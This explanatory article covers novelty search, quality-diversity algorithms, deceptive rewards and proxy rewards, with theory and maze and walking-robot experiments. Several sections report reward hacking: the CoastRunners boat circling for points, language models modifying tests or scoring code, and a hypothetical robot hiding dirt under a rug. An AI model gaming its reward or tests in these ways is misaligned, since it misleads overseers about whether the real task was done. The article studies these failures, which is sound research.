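# Novelty Search, Deceptive Rewards and Proxy Rewards in AI Training

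## Deceptive rewards, proxy rewards and how novelty search works

Novelty search is a way of training artificial agents that selects them for behaving differently from earlier agents, regardless of how well they do the task. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008 in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of AI in which a program repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions and copies the high scorers with small random changes. The score, called fitness, usually measures progress on the task. Novelty search scores candidates on how new their behavior is instead, and on some mazes it succeeds where following the task score nearly always fails. Rewards can also fail by being poor proxies for what the designers want, and it is much less obvious that ignoring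 the reward for a while helps with that.

### A robot stuck beside its goal

A neural network controls a small wheeled robot in a maze. Its inputs are the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and its outputs turn the robot and push it forward. The designers want the robot to reach the goal, so they score each controller by how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) write this score as f = b − d, where d is the remaining distance to the goal and b is a constant that keeps every score positive.

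This works well in an open room, where every step towards the goal raises the score. It can fail when there is a cul-de-sac that ends at a wall with the goal just behind it. Suppose a robot at the end of the cul-de-sac is 10 units from the goal, while the only real route first leads away to a corner 60 units from the goal. A controller that drives into the cul-de-sac scores b − 10. One that has learned the first half of the real route scores b − 60, so the program discards it. After some generations, the population consists of controllers that drive into the cul-de-sac and get stuck at the wall.

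This is a *deceptive reward*. The wanted behaviour scores highest, but following the gradient (the direction in which small changes raise the score) leads the search into dead ends. The discarded half-route controller was a *stepping stone*, an intermediate behaviour that may score badly but from which the search could have reached the wanted one. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the direct approach, but it doesn't free them. To escape, a person must first push them together, which looks like getting more stuck.

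The word "deception" had an older, narrower sense in the field, referring to small pieces of genome that combine badly. Lehman and Stanley use a looser one, in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Deception in this sense depends on the search method and the time allowed, so a reward that traps one algorithm may be harmless to another. They still locate the fault in the reward because it points the search in the wrong direction.

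Designers had remedies for deceptive rewards before novelty search. One was to lay out the stepping stones by hand, as a series of graded tasks. Researchers training a simulated two-legged walker first hung it from a string, because otherwise it fell over on every attempt and its score didn't reflect improvements in how it swung its legs. This approach requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, and for an ambitious task, often nobody does. Another remedy was to protect variety in the population, for example by making similar candidates compete mainly with each other. That slows convergence on a dead end, but selection still depends on the reward, so the search can end up in one anyway if dead ends are common enough.

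### When the maximum is the problem

Even when a search finds the highest-scoring agent, that agent often isn't what the designers wanted. It would be in the maze, but in many other tasks the score doesn't quite measure what they care about. The *true objective* is what the designers want from the agent, whether or not they can measure it. A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and maximizing it may produce something nobody wanted. Proxies are widespread in current AI training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code.

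*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which involved the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the points were a good enough proxy for racing well and trained an agent on them. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

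Newer systems do the same kind of thing with more ingenuity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that language models raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odder case, tracing its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to small incentives in training. According to Rogero, a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures.

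*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition based on comparing policies, which are an agent's rules for choosing actions. It defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the owner's reward rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, so it is not hackable.

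The test is severe because, once policies may choose actions at random, a proxy passes only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use, and start instead from how designers choose one. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that some ordinary "base" policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In their traffic example, the true objective is short commuting times and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal human driving, which is why average speed looked sensible, but they may not correlate under driving no human would do. This definition seems more useful for thinking about novelty, since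 novelty search looks for unusual behaviour.

So a deceptive reward and a proxy reward with a bad maximum are different faults, and a reward can have either one alone. Skalse and colleagues' test shows this quite neatly on the maze. Let the true objective be 1 for a controller that reaches the goal and 0 for any other, and consider only controllers that end in the same place every time. Any controller that reaches the goal beats any that does not, on closeness as well as on the true objective. No ranking flips, so the closeness reward is unhackable on this set, and it is still deceptive. (Let controllers behave randomly and flips appear: one that reaches the goal half the time and wanders far off otherwise can have a worse average closeness than a robot that always sits in the cul-de-sac.)

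A better search gets the maze robot out of the cul-de-sac, but it would only have made the boat circle more efficiently. Some cases combine both problems. DeepMind (2020) describes a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down instead. If the blocks were the same size, stacking and flipping would have earned about the same reward, so the reward did not distinguish between the two, and flipping was easier to find.

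### Novelty search, step by step

Lehman and Stanley addressed the first fault. They argued that if the reward cannot identify stepping stones, the search should instead reward any behaviour that differs significantly from what it has already found. They called novelty "a proxy for stepping stones". It is a proxy because a program can measure whether a behaviour is new but not whether it is a step towards the goal, and the two are not guaranteed to coincide.

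Everything then depends on what counts as different. A *behaviour descriptor* is the list of numbers that summarises what an agent did; papers also call it a behaviour characterisation or behaviour function. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, two numbers, and left out the route it took. The designers choose the descriptor, and it has to fit the task in much the way a reward does. Alongside the population the program keeps an *archive*, a stored set of past behaviours against which it compares new ones. One round goes like this:

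1. Run each candidate in the environment.
2. Compute its descriptor from what it did.
3. Find its k nearest neighbours in descriptor space, among both the current population and the archive, and average the distances to them. This average is the candidate's novelty.
4. If the novelty exceeds a fixed threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed the next candidates from the most novel ones, by mutation and crossover (mixing two parents' genomes), and start again.

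The program also checks whether any candidate has solved the task, so that it knows when to stop. That check has no influence on which candidates breed. In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and dist is whatever measure of difference the designers have chosen. (The original papers print the sum from i = 0, which comes to the same thing if the zeroth neighbour is the candidate itself, at distance zero.) A high ρ means that x lies in a sparsely visited region.

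Suppose the descriptor is a single number, so behaviours are points on a line, and leave the current population aside. The archive holds behaviours at 1, 2, 3 and 8, and k = 2. A candidate at 9 has its nearest neighbours at 8 and 3, at distances 1 and 6, so ρ = (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. A candidate at 2.5 has neighbours at 2 and 3, each 0.5 away, so ρ = 0.5. The candidate at 9 therefore breeds, while the one at 2.5 probably does not. The scores would be the same even if the goal were at 2.5, although the stopping check would then end the run.

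With a threshold of 2, the candidate at 9 also enters the archive. A second arrival at 9 now has neighbours at distances 0 and 1 and scores only 0.5. To score 3.5 again on that side, a candidate has to reach 12, where the neighbours at 9 and 8 are 3 and 4 away. So the score keeps rewarding candidates for moving outwards from where the search has been. Without a record of old behaviours, the population could drift from one region to another and back, scoring as novel each time. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call this problem cycling and think the archive limits it without quite eliminating it.

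Implementations differ in how they keep the archive. Lehman and Stanley used the threshold in their maze work, then added behaviours at random in later work on virtual creatures. Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, add everything and, once the archive is full, delete the least novel members. The distance measure also varies. For the maze, it was the squared distance between final positions, which gives distant neighbours more weight than the plain distance above.

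In the maze, novelty search should run roughly as follows. The first controllers drive into a wall and stop. The novelty score favours those that hit a different wall, whether or not it is nearer the goal. Once the archive covers the walls within easy reach, a controller can score well only if it avoids hitting a wall straight away, which takes some steering. Eventually the places left to reach, including the goal, lie deep in the maze.

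### Why this might not take forever

Novelty search has no information about where the goal is, which raises the concern that it just tries every possible controller. That would eventually find a solution, but would take an absurd amount of computation. Lehman and Stanley gave two reasons to expect novelty search to do better.

Many different controllers produce the same behaviour. The space of possible networks is effectively infinite because the algorithm can always add another connection, but all networks that leave the robot in the same spot in the maze have the same descriptor. If designers treat positions within one unit of each other as the same, a maze 100 units square has about 10,000 behaviours to find. Physics and the robot's body narrow the search, whereas an ordinary search would rely on the reward to do this.

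The other reason is the order in which behaviours appear. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on top of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with small, simple networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. A network with five connections can only do simple things, so the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones. Erratic behaviours come late because they usually need large networks. Lehman and Stanley consider this order principled because simple solutions are generally preferable, though it differs from the usual progression from low scores to high.

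Both arguments are plausible, but each has conditions. The collapse helps only if the descriptor is coarse enough to merge pointless variations and the space of behaviours is bounded. Without the maze's outer wall, a robot could keep being new forever by stopping at slightly different places in the empty field outside. The argument from order depends more on NEAT than on novelty. An algorithm that trains a large network of fixed size can produce erratic behaviour from the first generation, so its behaviours don't automatically appear in that order. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for tasks with deceptive rewards, an intuitive choice of descriptor and limits on what behaviours are possible.

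### Putting quality back in

Novelty alone is sometimes useless. Suppose that designers want walking creatures of many shapes and choose height and mass as the descriptor. The search will find many new heights and masses, but nothing rewards the creatures for moving. Adding a score for speed would reward movement, but if all the creatures compete on it together, the shapes best suited to running take over. Lehman and Stanley give the example of an ant, which will never outrun a cheetah even if it is a very good ant.

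*Quality-diversity search* looks for many different behaviours, each as good as possible on a quality score. A *niche* is a region of descriptor space within which candidates compete on quality. Pugh and colleagues define the task as dividing the whole descriptor space into niches and maximising quality in each, treating all niches as equally important. The two algorithms that dominate the early literature reintroduce the quality score at different points.

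Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, proposed the older of the two:

1. Run each candidate and record its descriptor and its quality score, here the distance the creature travelled.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours in descriptor space (they used 15) and compute its novelty as before.
3. Count how many of those neighbours have a lower quality score. The count is the candidate's local competition score.
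4. Rank the candidates on novelty and local competition together, and breed from the top of the ranking.

The ranking in the last step is a Pareto ranking. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A creature with novelty 4 that beats 3 neighbours and a creature with novelty 2 that beats 12 do not dominate each other, so both rank high; one with novelty 1 that beats 2 neighbours loses to both. (Their experiments included a further score for genetic variety, which protects new body parts while evolution is still adjusting to them.)

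A creature's quality score therefore depends only on how it compares with its neighbours, ranging from zero if they are all faster to full marks if they are all slower, whatever its own speed. Mouret and Clune point out that this is a weakness early in a run, when the archive is nearly empty and the nearest neighbours may be far away. On the line above, the candidate at 9 would have to compete with the behaviour at 3, which may belong to a very different sort of creature.

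Their own algorithm, *MAP-Elites*, fixes the niches in advance. The name is short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, the phenotype being the creature that a genome produces. The designers choose a quality score and a descriptor, and cut each dimension of the descriptor into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. Then:

1. Generate a number of random candidates, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. Where several land in one cell, keep the best.
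2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
3. Run the copy and compute its descriptor and quality score.
4. If its cell is empty, put it there. If the cell has an occupant, the copy replaces it only by scoring higher; otherwise discard the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

Variety comes from accepting any candidate whose cell is empty, without a separate population or a novelty score. On the line, with cells two units wide, a candidate at 9 whose cell is empty is kept however badly it performs, while a candidate at 2.5 has to outscore whatever already occupies the cell from 2 to 4. Quality matters only when two candidates fall in the same cell, where the higher-scoring one is kept. It doesn't affect which cell supplies the next parent.

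The quality score can also reintroduce a bad proxy. If MAP-Elites uses CoastRunners points as its quality score and the boat's average position as its descriptor, the cell containing the lagoon will keep whichever boat the search finds that scores highest by circling. Other cells may contain boats that race properly, but no one could tell from the scores that these are the ones the designers wanted.

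Deception can also return within a single cell. Each cell keeps only its best candidate, so Pugh and colleagues note that the search may stall if every path to a better one leads through candidates that score worse. The search can get around this if the path passes through other cells. A mediocre candidate survives if it lands in a different cell that is empty or holds something worse, and its descendants can later return and take over the first cell. Mouret and Clune count this movement between cells among the method's main advantages. Whether a stepping stone lands in a different cell from the higher-scoring candidate that would displace it depends on the descriptor and on how finely the designers divide it.

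## Theory: what ignoring the reward can and cannot guarantee

The task reward cannot steer novelty search, because the novelty score doesn't include it. Two runs with the same random numbers but different task rewards would breed the same candidates and build the same archive, except that they might stop at different times. A deceptive reward therefore cannot lead the search into a dead end, and a proxy reward that favors driving in circles cannot lead it to that behavior. MAP-Elites is only partly protected, because it uses the quality score to choose between candidates that fall in the same cell.

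But the search produces an archive of perhaps thousands of agents, and the designers usually want one, so they have to decide when to stop and which agent to use. In the maze this is easy, because the program can check whether the robot has reached the goal, which is the true objective. There is no such check for a clean house or a helpful answer, which is why designers use a proxy. If they then pick the agent with the highest proxy score, they still end up with the one that best exploits the proxy's errors, even though the search didn't use the proxy.

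Searching for longer doesn't fix this and can make it worse. Adding an agent to an archive never lowers the best true score in it, but it can lower the true score of the agent the designers choose, if the new agent beats the others on the proxy but does the job badly. A search that is good at finding unusual behaviour has more chances to find such an agent.

### A robot that hides the dirt

Suppose a household robot's proxy reward is 10 points for leaving no visible dirt, plus up to 2 more for doing so early. The owner wants the dirt out of the house and doesn't mind how long it takes. One robot carries the dirt to the bin, and another sweeps it under the rug and finishes early.

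| | Proxy reward | True objective | Visible dirt at the end | Where the dirt went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 10 | 10 | none | bin |
| Hider | 12 | 0 | none | under the rug |

Suppose the descriptor is the amount of visible dirt at the end. Both robots then have the same descriptor, although they differ in the one way the owner cares about. This is called *aliasing*. MAP-Elites puts both in one cell and keeps the hider, which scores 12, regardless of which arrives first. Inspecting the archive afterwards can't reveal the cleaner, because it is no longer there. Pure novelty search isn't biased towards the hider, but it isn't much better. Whichever robot comes later is at distance zero from the earlier one and earns little novelty, so which of them the archive holds is mostly luck.

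If the descriptor also records where the dirt went, the robots land in different cells and both survive. Designers who choose by the proxy still pick the robot that hides dirt, because it scores 12 and the one that cleans scores 10. To pick the one that cleans, they need a better test or an inspector who looks under the rug.

A descriptor is easier to specify than a reward. The designer only has to list the places where dirt can end up, without deciding which are acceptable or how many points each is worth, and the inspector can then look at one robot per place instead of thousands. This helps when designers can name what matters but can't score it. For rugs, a penalty in the reward would probably have been enough, since a designer who knew to record where the dirt went could have added one. If nobody thought of dirt going under a rug, the descriptor and the reward will both miss it.

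*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of information in the rewards used for language models. In this account, a proxy is a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score equally. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about why reward hacking happens. A descriptor is also a compression, but it causes harm earlier because it determines which agents remain for the designers to choose from.

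### When a proxy is safe to choose by

The proxy fails Skalse and colleagues' hackability test here, because it ranks the hider above the cleaner, while the true objective ranks the cleaner higher.

How strict the test is depends on which set of policies it covers. Only a constant proxy or one with the true ranking passes if the set has "volume", meaning roughly that it contains some policy along with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. The reason is easiest to see for robots that can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies and then stick with the result. Suppose the best policy earns 10 on both rewards, the worst earns 0 on both, and a third earns 6 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward. A robot that tosses a fair coin between best and worst averages 5 on both, so the third policy beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. The same problem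 arises whenever a policy's position between worst and best differs between the two rewards, because a robot with a suitably weighted coin will average somewhere between those two positions.

The proof is harder for policies that make a fresh random choice at every step, but it relies on the same kind of linearity, because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only those that hardly randomise, because those sets also have volume.

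An archive is finite, and the result for finite sets is more encouraging. Given any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a non-constant proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But this only shows that such a proxy exists. To check whether their own proxy is unhackable, the designers would need to know the true value of the agents in the archive, which would make a proxy unnecessary.

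It also follows from the definition that adding policies to an archive can make it unsafe to rank by the proxy, but can never make an unsafe archive safe. An archive that holds the cleaner and a robot that does nothing is safe until the search adds the hider, and it stays unsafe whatever the search adds later. Skalse and colleagues found a related problem when they studied *simplifications*, proxies that ignore some distinctions the true reward makes but never reverse one. More diverse sets of policies, which novelty search is designed to produce, leave less room for a simplification.

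Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, and an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find these. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. This argument is weaker for novelty search, which deliberately collects low-scoring behaviours. Its archive may contain an excellent agent that the proxy underrates, but designers who choose by the proxy will not select it.

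It isn't clear how far the theorem covers large learned agents. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which a language model with a limited context arguably satisfies, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The assumption that the set of policies has volume is more doubtful. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are situations it might meet, so the policies it can express may form a thin surface with no volume. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow a useful unhackable proxy and others don't. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that every useful proxy for a real network is hackable, although counting on the exceptions would be rash. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards for training in a safe, controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

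The weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which asks only that proxy and true reward correlate under an ordinary base policy, does lead to a positive guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of it. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then a new policy's true gain over the base policy is at least

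r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where r is the correlation, g is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy behaves more unusually for the same proxy score, so that χ² = 5, the bound drops to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and no longer rules out a loss. The bound doesn't apply at all to a policy that enters situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

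A candidate can be new in descriptor space without having a high χ², since a robot can stop somewhere new after an ordinary drive. Still, nothing keeps a search that rewards departures from past behaviour where the correlation holds. For large agents, r is also unknown, because the true reward is unknown.

### Errors that stall learning and errors that reward the wrong output

Novelty search more plausibly helps with a different kind of error, one that stalls learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in a proxy reward by their effect on policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient shifts probability towards outputs that score above the model's current average. One harmful error is to give a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Another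 is to give a bad output a middling reward when the model starts out more likely to produce it than the best output. Learning can then stall around the bad output for a long time, even though the best output still has the highest reward.

Learning can stall even when the reward contains no error. In the simplest case they analyse, each output has a score that sets its probability, and this score grows at a rate equal to

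probability × (reward − current average reward).

In one of their experiments, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the model starts with probability 0.001 on the best output and 0.1 on the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.818. The best output's score grows at 0.001 × 1.818, or about 0.0018, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.618, or about 0.16, which is about 90 times faster. Before long almost all the probability is on the mediocre output, and the updates become tiny. Shang and colleagues' example of a beneficial error is an incorrect reward that gives the mediocre output the minimum score. They prove that training on the true reward can be slower than training on this one by any amount if the best output starts out unlikely enough.

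This kind of stalling is deception in a very different learner from the maze robot, and it's the sort of problem novelty search was designed to solve. Once the mediocre output is in an archive, producing it again gets a low novelty score. Shang and colleagues did not study novelty search, so this is an inference. Novelty search offers no comparable help when a bad output has the highest reward, and it may even remove a protection. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs do almost no harm over a limited period of training, because policy gradient gives those outputs so little weight. Novelty search is designed to reach improbable behaviour, so an error that would have been harmless in ordinary training could decide the outcome when designers rank a wide archive by the same proxy.

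The proofs assume a very simple model, a single prompt, and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. Large language models meet none of these conditions, though experiments on small ones support part of the theory. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier from the start, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both taught it both. In other cases with a similar gap in difficulty, the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also adjusted the standard accuracy measure for reward models to account for how harmful each error is. This usually made it a better predictor of how well training would go, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

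### What covering the descriptor space achieves

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, assert that a search that ignores the reward behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of the descriptor space. This would be useful because a program cannot sample that space directly. It can only pick network weights at random, and most random networks may behave in much the same way, such as driving into the nearest wall. They checked their model on one classic experiment, and Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, describe the claim as a hypothesis. Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, reports a related result for simplified versions of novelty search, whose archives settle into an ε-net. This is roughly a set of points spaced so that every possible behaviour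 is close to one of them but the points are not crowded together.

If the claim is right, a search that samples N equal cells uniformly needs N tries on average to hit a particular one, or about 10,000 in the maze. With four numbers in the descriptor instead of two, and 100 intervals for each, it needs 100 million tries. A descriptor that captured everything important about a language model's answers would need many more than four numbers. The sampling is also uniform only across cells, so if hiders outnumber cleaners a thousand to one among robots that leave no visible dirt, sampling evenly over visible dirt does not change that ratio.

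A second line of work concerns *evolvability*, which here means an agent's capacity to produce varied offspring. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) measures it by making thousands of mutated copies of an agent, then computing what share of the descriptor cells the copies reach and how evenly they spread over those cells. The paper compares novelty search with three alternatives, which follow the task score, choose parents at random, or push outwards from the explored region. The tests were a toy problem, a maze and a simulated arm pushing a ball. The offspring of individual agents from novelty search reached more cells and covered them more evenly, and this advantage lasted long after the search had reached the edges of the space.

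Doncieux and colleagues' explanation is that what counts as novel keeps changing. When agents gather in one region, behaviour there stops being novel, so the lineages that survive are those whose offspring can move far away. To test this, they restarted the population with random agents and froze the set of past behaviours used to compute novelty. Evolvability stayed low with the frozen set but recovered quickly with the normal, changing one.

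"Inevitable" is too strong. The same paper acknowledges that the effect may fail where small changes easily break an agent, as with walking robots, because too few offspring behave in new ways. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) adds that choosing the most novel agents in each generation is greedy and might reduce diversity later. The descriptor must also suit the task. If it records only which way the maze robot faces at the end, a robot that spins on the spot can produce every possible value without exploring the maze. Even agents with the same descriptor can differ in how likely their descendants are to do well, which *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) calls descendant fitness probability. The networks in the maze and arm experiments had only two layers of ten neurons, so the results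 are weak evidence about random changes to networks with billions of weights.

Covering behaviours evenly isn't safe in itself, either. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one that draws each state of the world uniformly at random, is typically far worse for people than deploying no agent. People have already put a lot of work into improving the present state, just as rearranging a furnished house at random would almost always make it worse. An archive spread evenly over robot behaviours differs from a random sequence of world states, so the argument doesn't transfer exactly. But it's still a good reason not to deploy an agent selected only for novelty, and not to run the search outside a simulator.

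### Running times that researchers have proved

The strongest theoretical results concern how long MAP-Elites takes on problems much simpler than controlling a robot. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) study strings of n zeros and ones, with the number of ones as the descriptor and random bit flips as mutation. They prove that MAP-Elites fills all n + 1 cells in an average time of order n² log n at most, whatever the quality score. This is because one bit flip can turn a string in a filled cell into one that belongs in an empty cell beside it, and MAP-Elites keeps any string that reaches an empty cell.

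This is enough to solve some thoroughly deceptive problems. In a trap function, the score rises as the number of ones falls, except that the string of all ones scores highest. A search that follows the score moves toward all zeros, and then has to flip every bit at once to reach the best string. MAP-Elites finds the best string within the n² log n bound because no other string shares its cell.

The proof depends on how well the descriptor fits the score. Swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at some positions breaks the proof, because the best string may then share a cell with many others. For n = 20, the middle cell covers 184,756 strings, and MAP-Elites keeps only the best it has found. If the score is deceptive within such a cell, finding the best string there can take exponential time. Coarser cells can also slow the search. When each cell covers k different counts of ones, competition on quality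 can push an occupant to the far end of its cell, and a mutation then has to flip k bits at once to reach the next cell. Bossek and Sudholt show that the time to fill the cells can grow exponentially with k.

Qian and colleagues compare MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary search that has the same population size and mutations but keeps whichever candidates score highest overall. In one of their problems, a network has 102 points on one side and 198 on the other, with a link between every pair across, and the task is to choose at most 102 points that touch as many links as possible. Choosing the whole smaller side touches all 20,196 links. Choosing 102 points on the larger side touches only 10,404, but swapping a few of them for points on the smaller side lowers the score, and it takes seven swaps at once to raise it. The ordinary search can get stuck there. MAP-Elites uses the number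 of chosen points as its descriptor, so it also keeps the best selection it has found of each size, however low the score, and can build up a good selection one point at a time.

For a broad class of problems that includes this one, Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible score in polynomial time. On networks of this kind, the ordinary search needs exponential time on average to do much better than half the best possible score. That average is a little misleading, because the proof multiplies the probability of an extremely unlucky start, which shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, by an escape time that grows faster than the probability shrinks. This shows that a few runs take extremely long, but not whether a typical run gets stuck.

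All these theorems assume short mathematical objects, an exact score and a descriptor chosen by someone who understands the problem's structure. The weights of a large neural network are not related so simply to what the network does. The theorems are also only about the score, which may differ from what people want. If the score is a proxy, the theorems still hold, but they guarantee only that MAP-Elites will quickly find an agent with a high proxy score, whether or not that agent is useful.

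## Maze and walking-robot experiments

The maze robot stuck beside its goal comes from experiments that Lehman and Stanley began in 2008. They published the full results in 2011, along with a harder test on a simulated walking robot. The networks are tiny by current standards. Most of the maze solvers have a few dozen connections, and a typical walker has a few hundred at most.

### Two mazes

The robot has six rangefinders, each measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, and four sensors that work as a compass. Each compass sensor switches on when the goal lies in its quarter of the robot's surroundings. The compass does not detect walls, so a robot in a dead end can sense that the goal is straight ahead but not which way to go around the wall.

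In the medium maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, but a robot can score higher by following part of the real route. The hard maze is more deceptive because its real route passes through places that score much worse than the dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT with identical settings and populations of 250. One scored each robot by its closeness to the goal, one by the novelty of its final position, and one at random. Mutation sometimes produces a maze solver by luck, so a score helps only if it beats random scoring. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (attempts by one robot) per run. A run succeeded when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

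| | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

Following the reward solved the medium maze but took three times as long as novelty search. Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, but a gap this size over 40 runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. Random selection solved the maze about half the time, so solving it doesn't require much guidance of any kind.

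The methods differed much more clearly on the hard maze. Selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random, while novelty search failed only once and took 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded. Lehman and Stanley point out that the version that followed the reward did poorly even though NEAT already has a mechanism for protecting variety.

Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium maze averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for reward-following. Lehman and Stanley think this suggests that novelty search builds complexity more efficiently. Shorter runs may partly explain the difference in the maze, since NEAT keeps adding connections as it runs, but there was a similar difference in the walking-robot experiment.

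The archive could grow without limit, making novelty scores slower to compute. Lehman and Stanley therefore repeated the hard-maze experiment with an archive of only 250 behaviours, in which each new entry overwrote the oldest. Novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs, in about the same time as before.

They consider the comparison fair because both scores use only the robot's final position. The scores do use the same measurement, but choosing final position as the descriptor already builds in an assumption about which part of the robot's behaviour matters. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* says the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect performance, but need not know how they affect it.

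### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's other test was a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation. Each hip moves in two directions and each knee in one. The robot has no torso, and its knees bend backwards like a bird's. The network that controls it has only two inputs, which register whether each foot is touching the ground, so the robot can't sense its tilt or its joint angles. Researchers usually make this task easier by building in symmetry or a rhythm, or by simplifying the early stages. Lehman and Stanley used none of these aids because they wanted the test to be as hard as possible.

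The walking robot's reward was the squared distance it had travelled after 15 simulated seconds, or by the time it fell. This reward is deceptive because almost all early robots fall over, and the ones that fall furthest forward score best. A robot that starts to swing its legs in a rhythm may fall sooner, so the search discards it, along with the rhythm needed for walking.

The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second, so it recorded how the robot moved as well as where it ended up. The reward did not use all of this information. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can use the timing without favouring a particular style of walking, which a reward could not have done.

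In 50 runs of each method, the best robot from each run travelled 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with reward-following. The longest distance was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for reward-following. Only three reward-following runs produced a robot that travelled more than 4 metres. Eighty percent of the novelty search runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40 percent of the reward-following runs converged on robots that took fewer than four steps.

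The walking-robot result is weaker than the hard-maze result. Novelty search varied much more from run to run than reward-based search, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04, so a few excellent walkers probably raised its average considerably. The experiment also had no random-selection control, so it doesn't show whether following the reward was any better than selecting at random.

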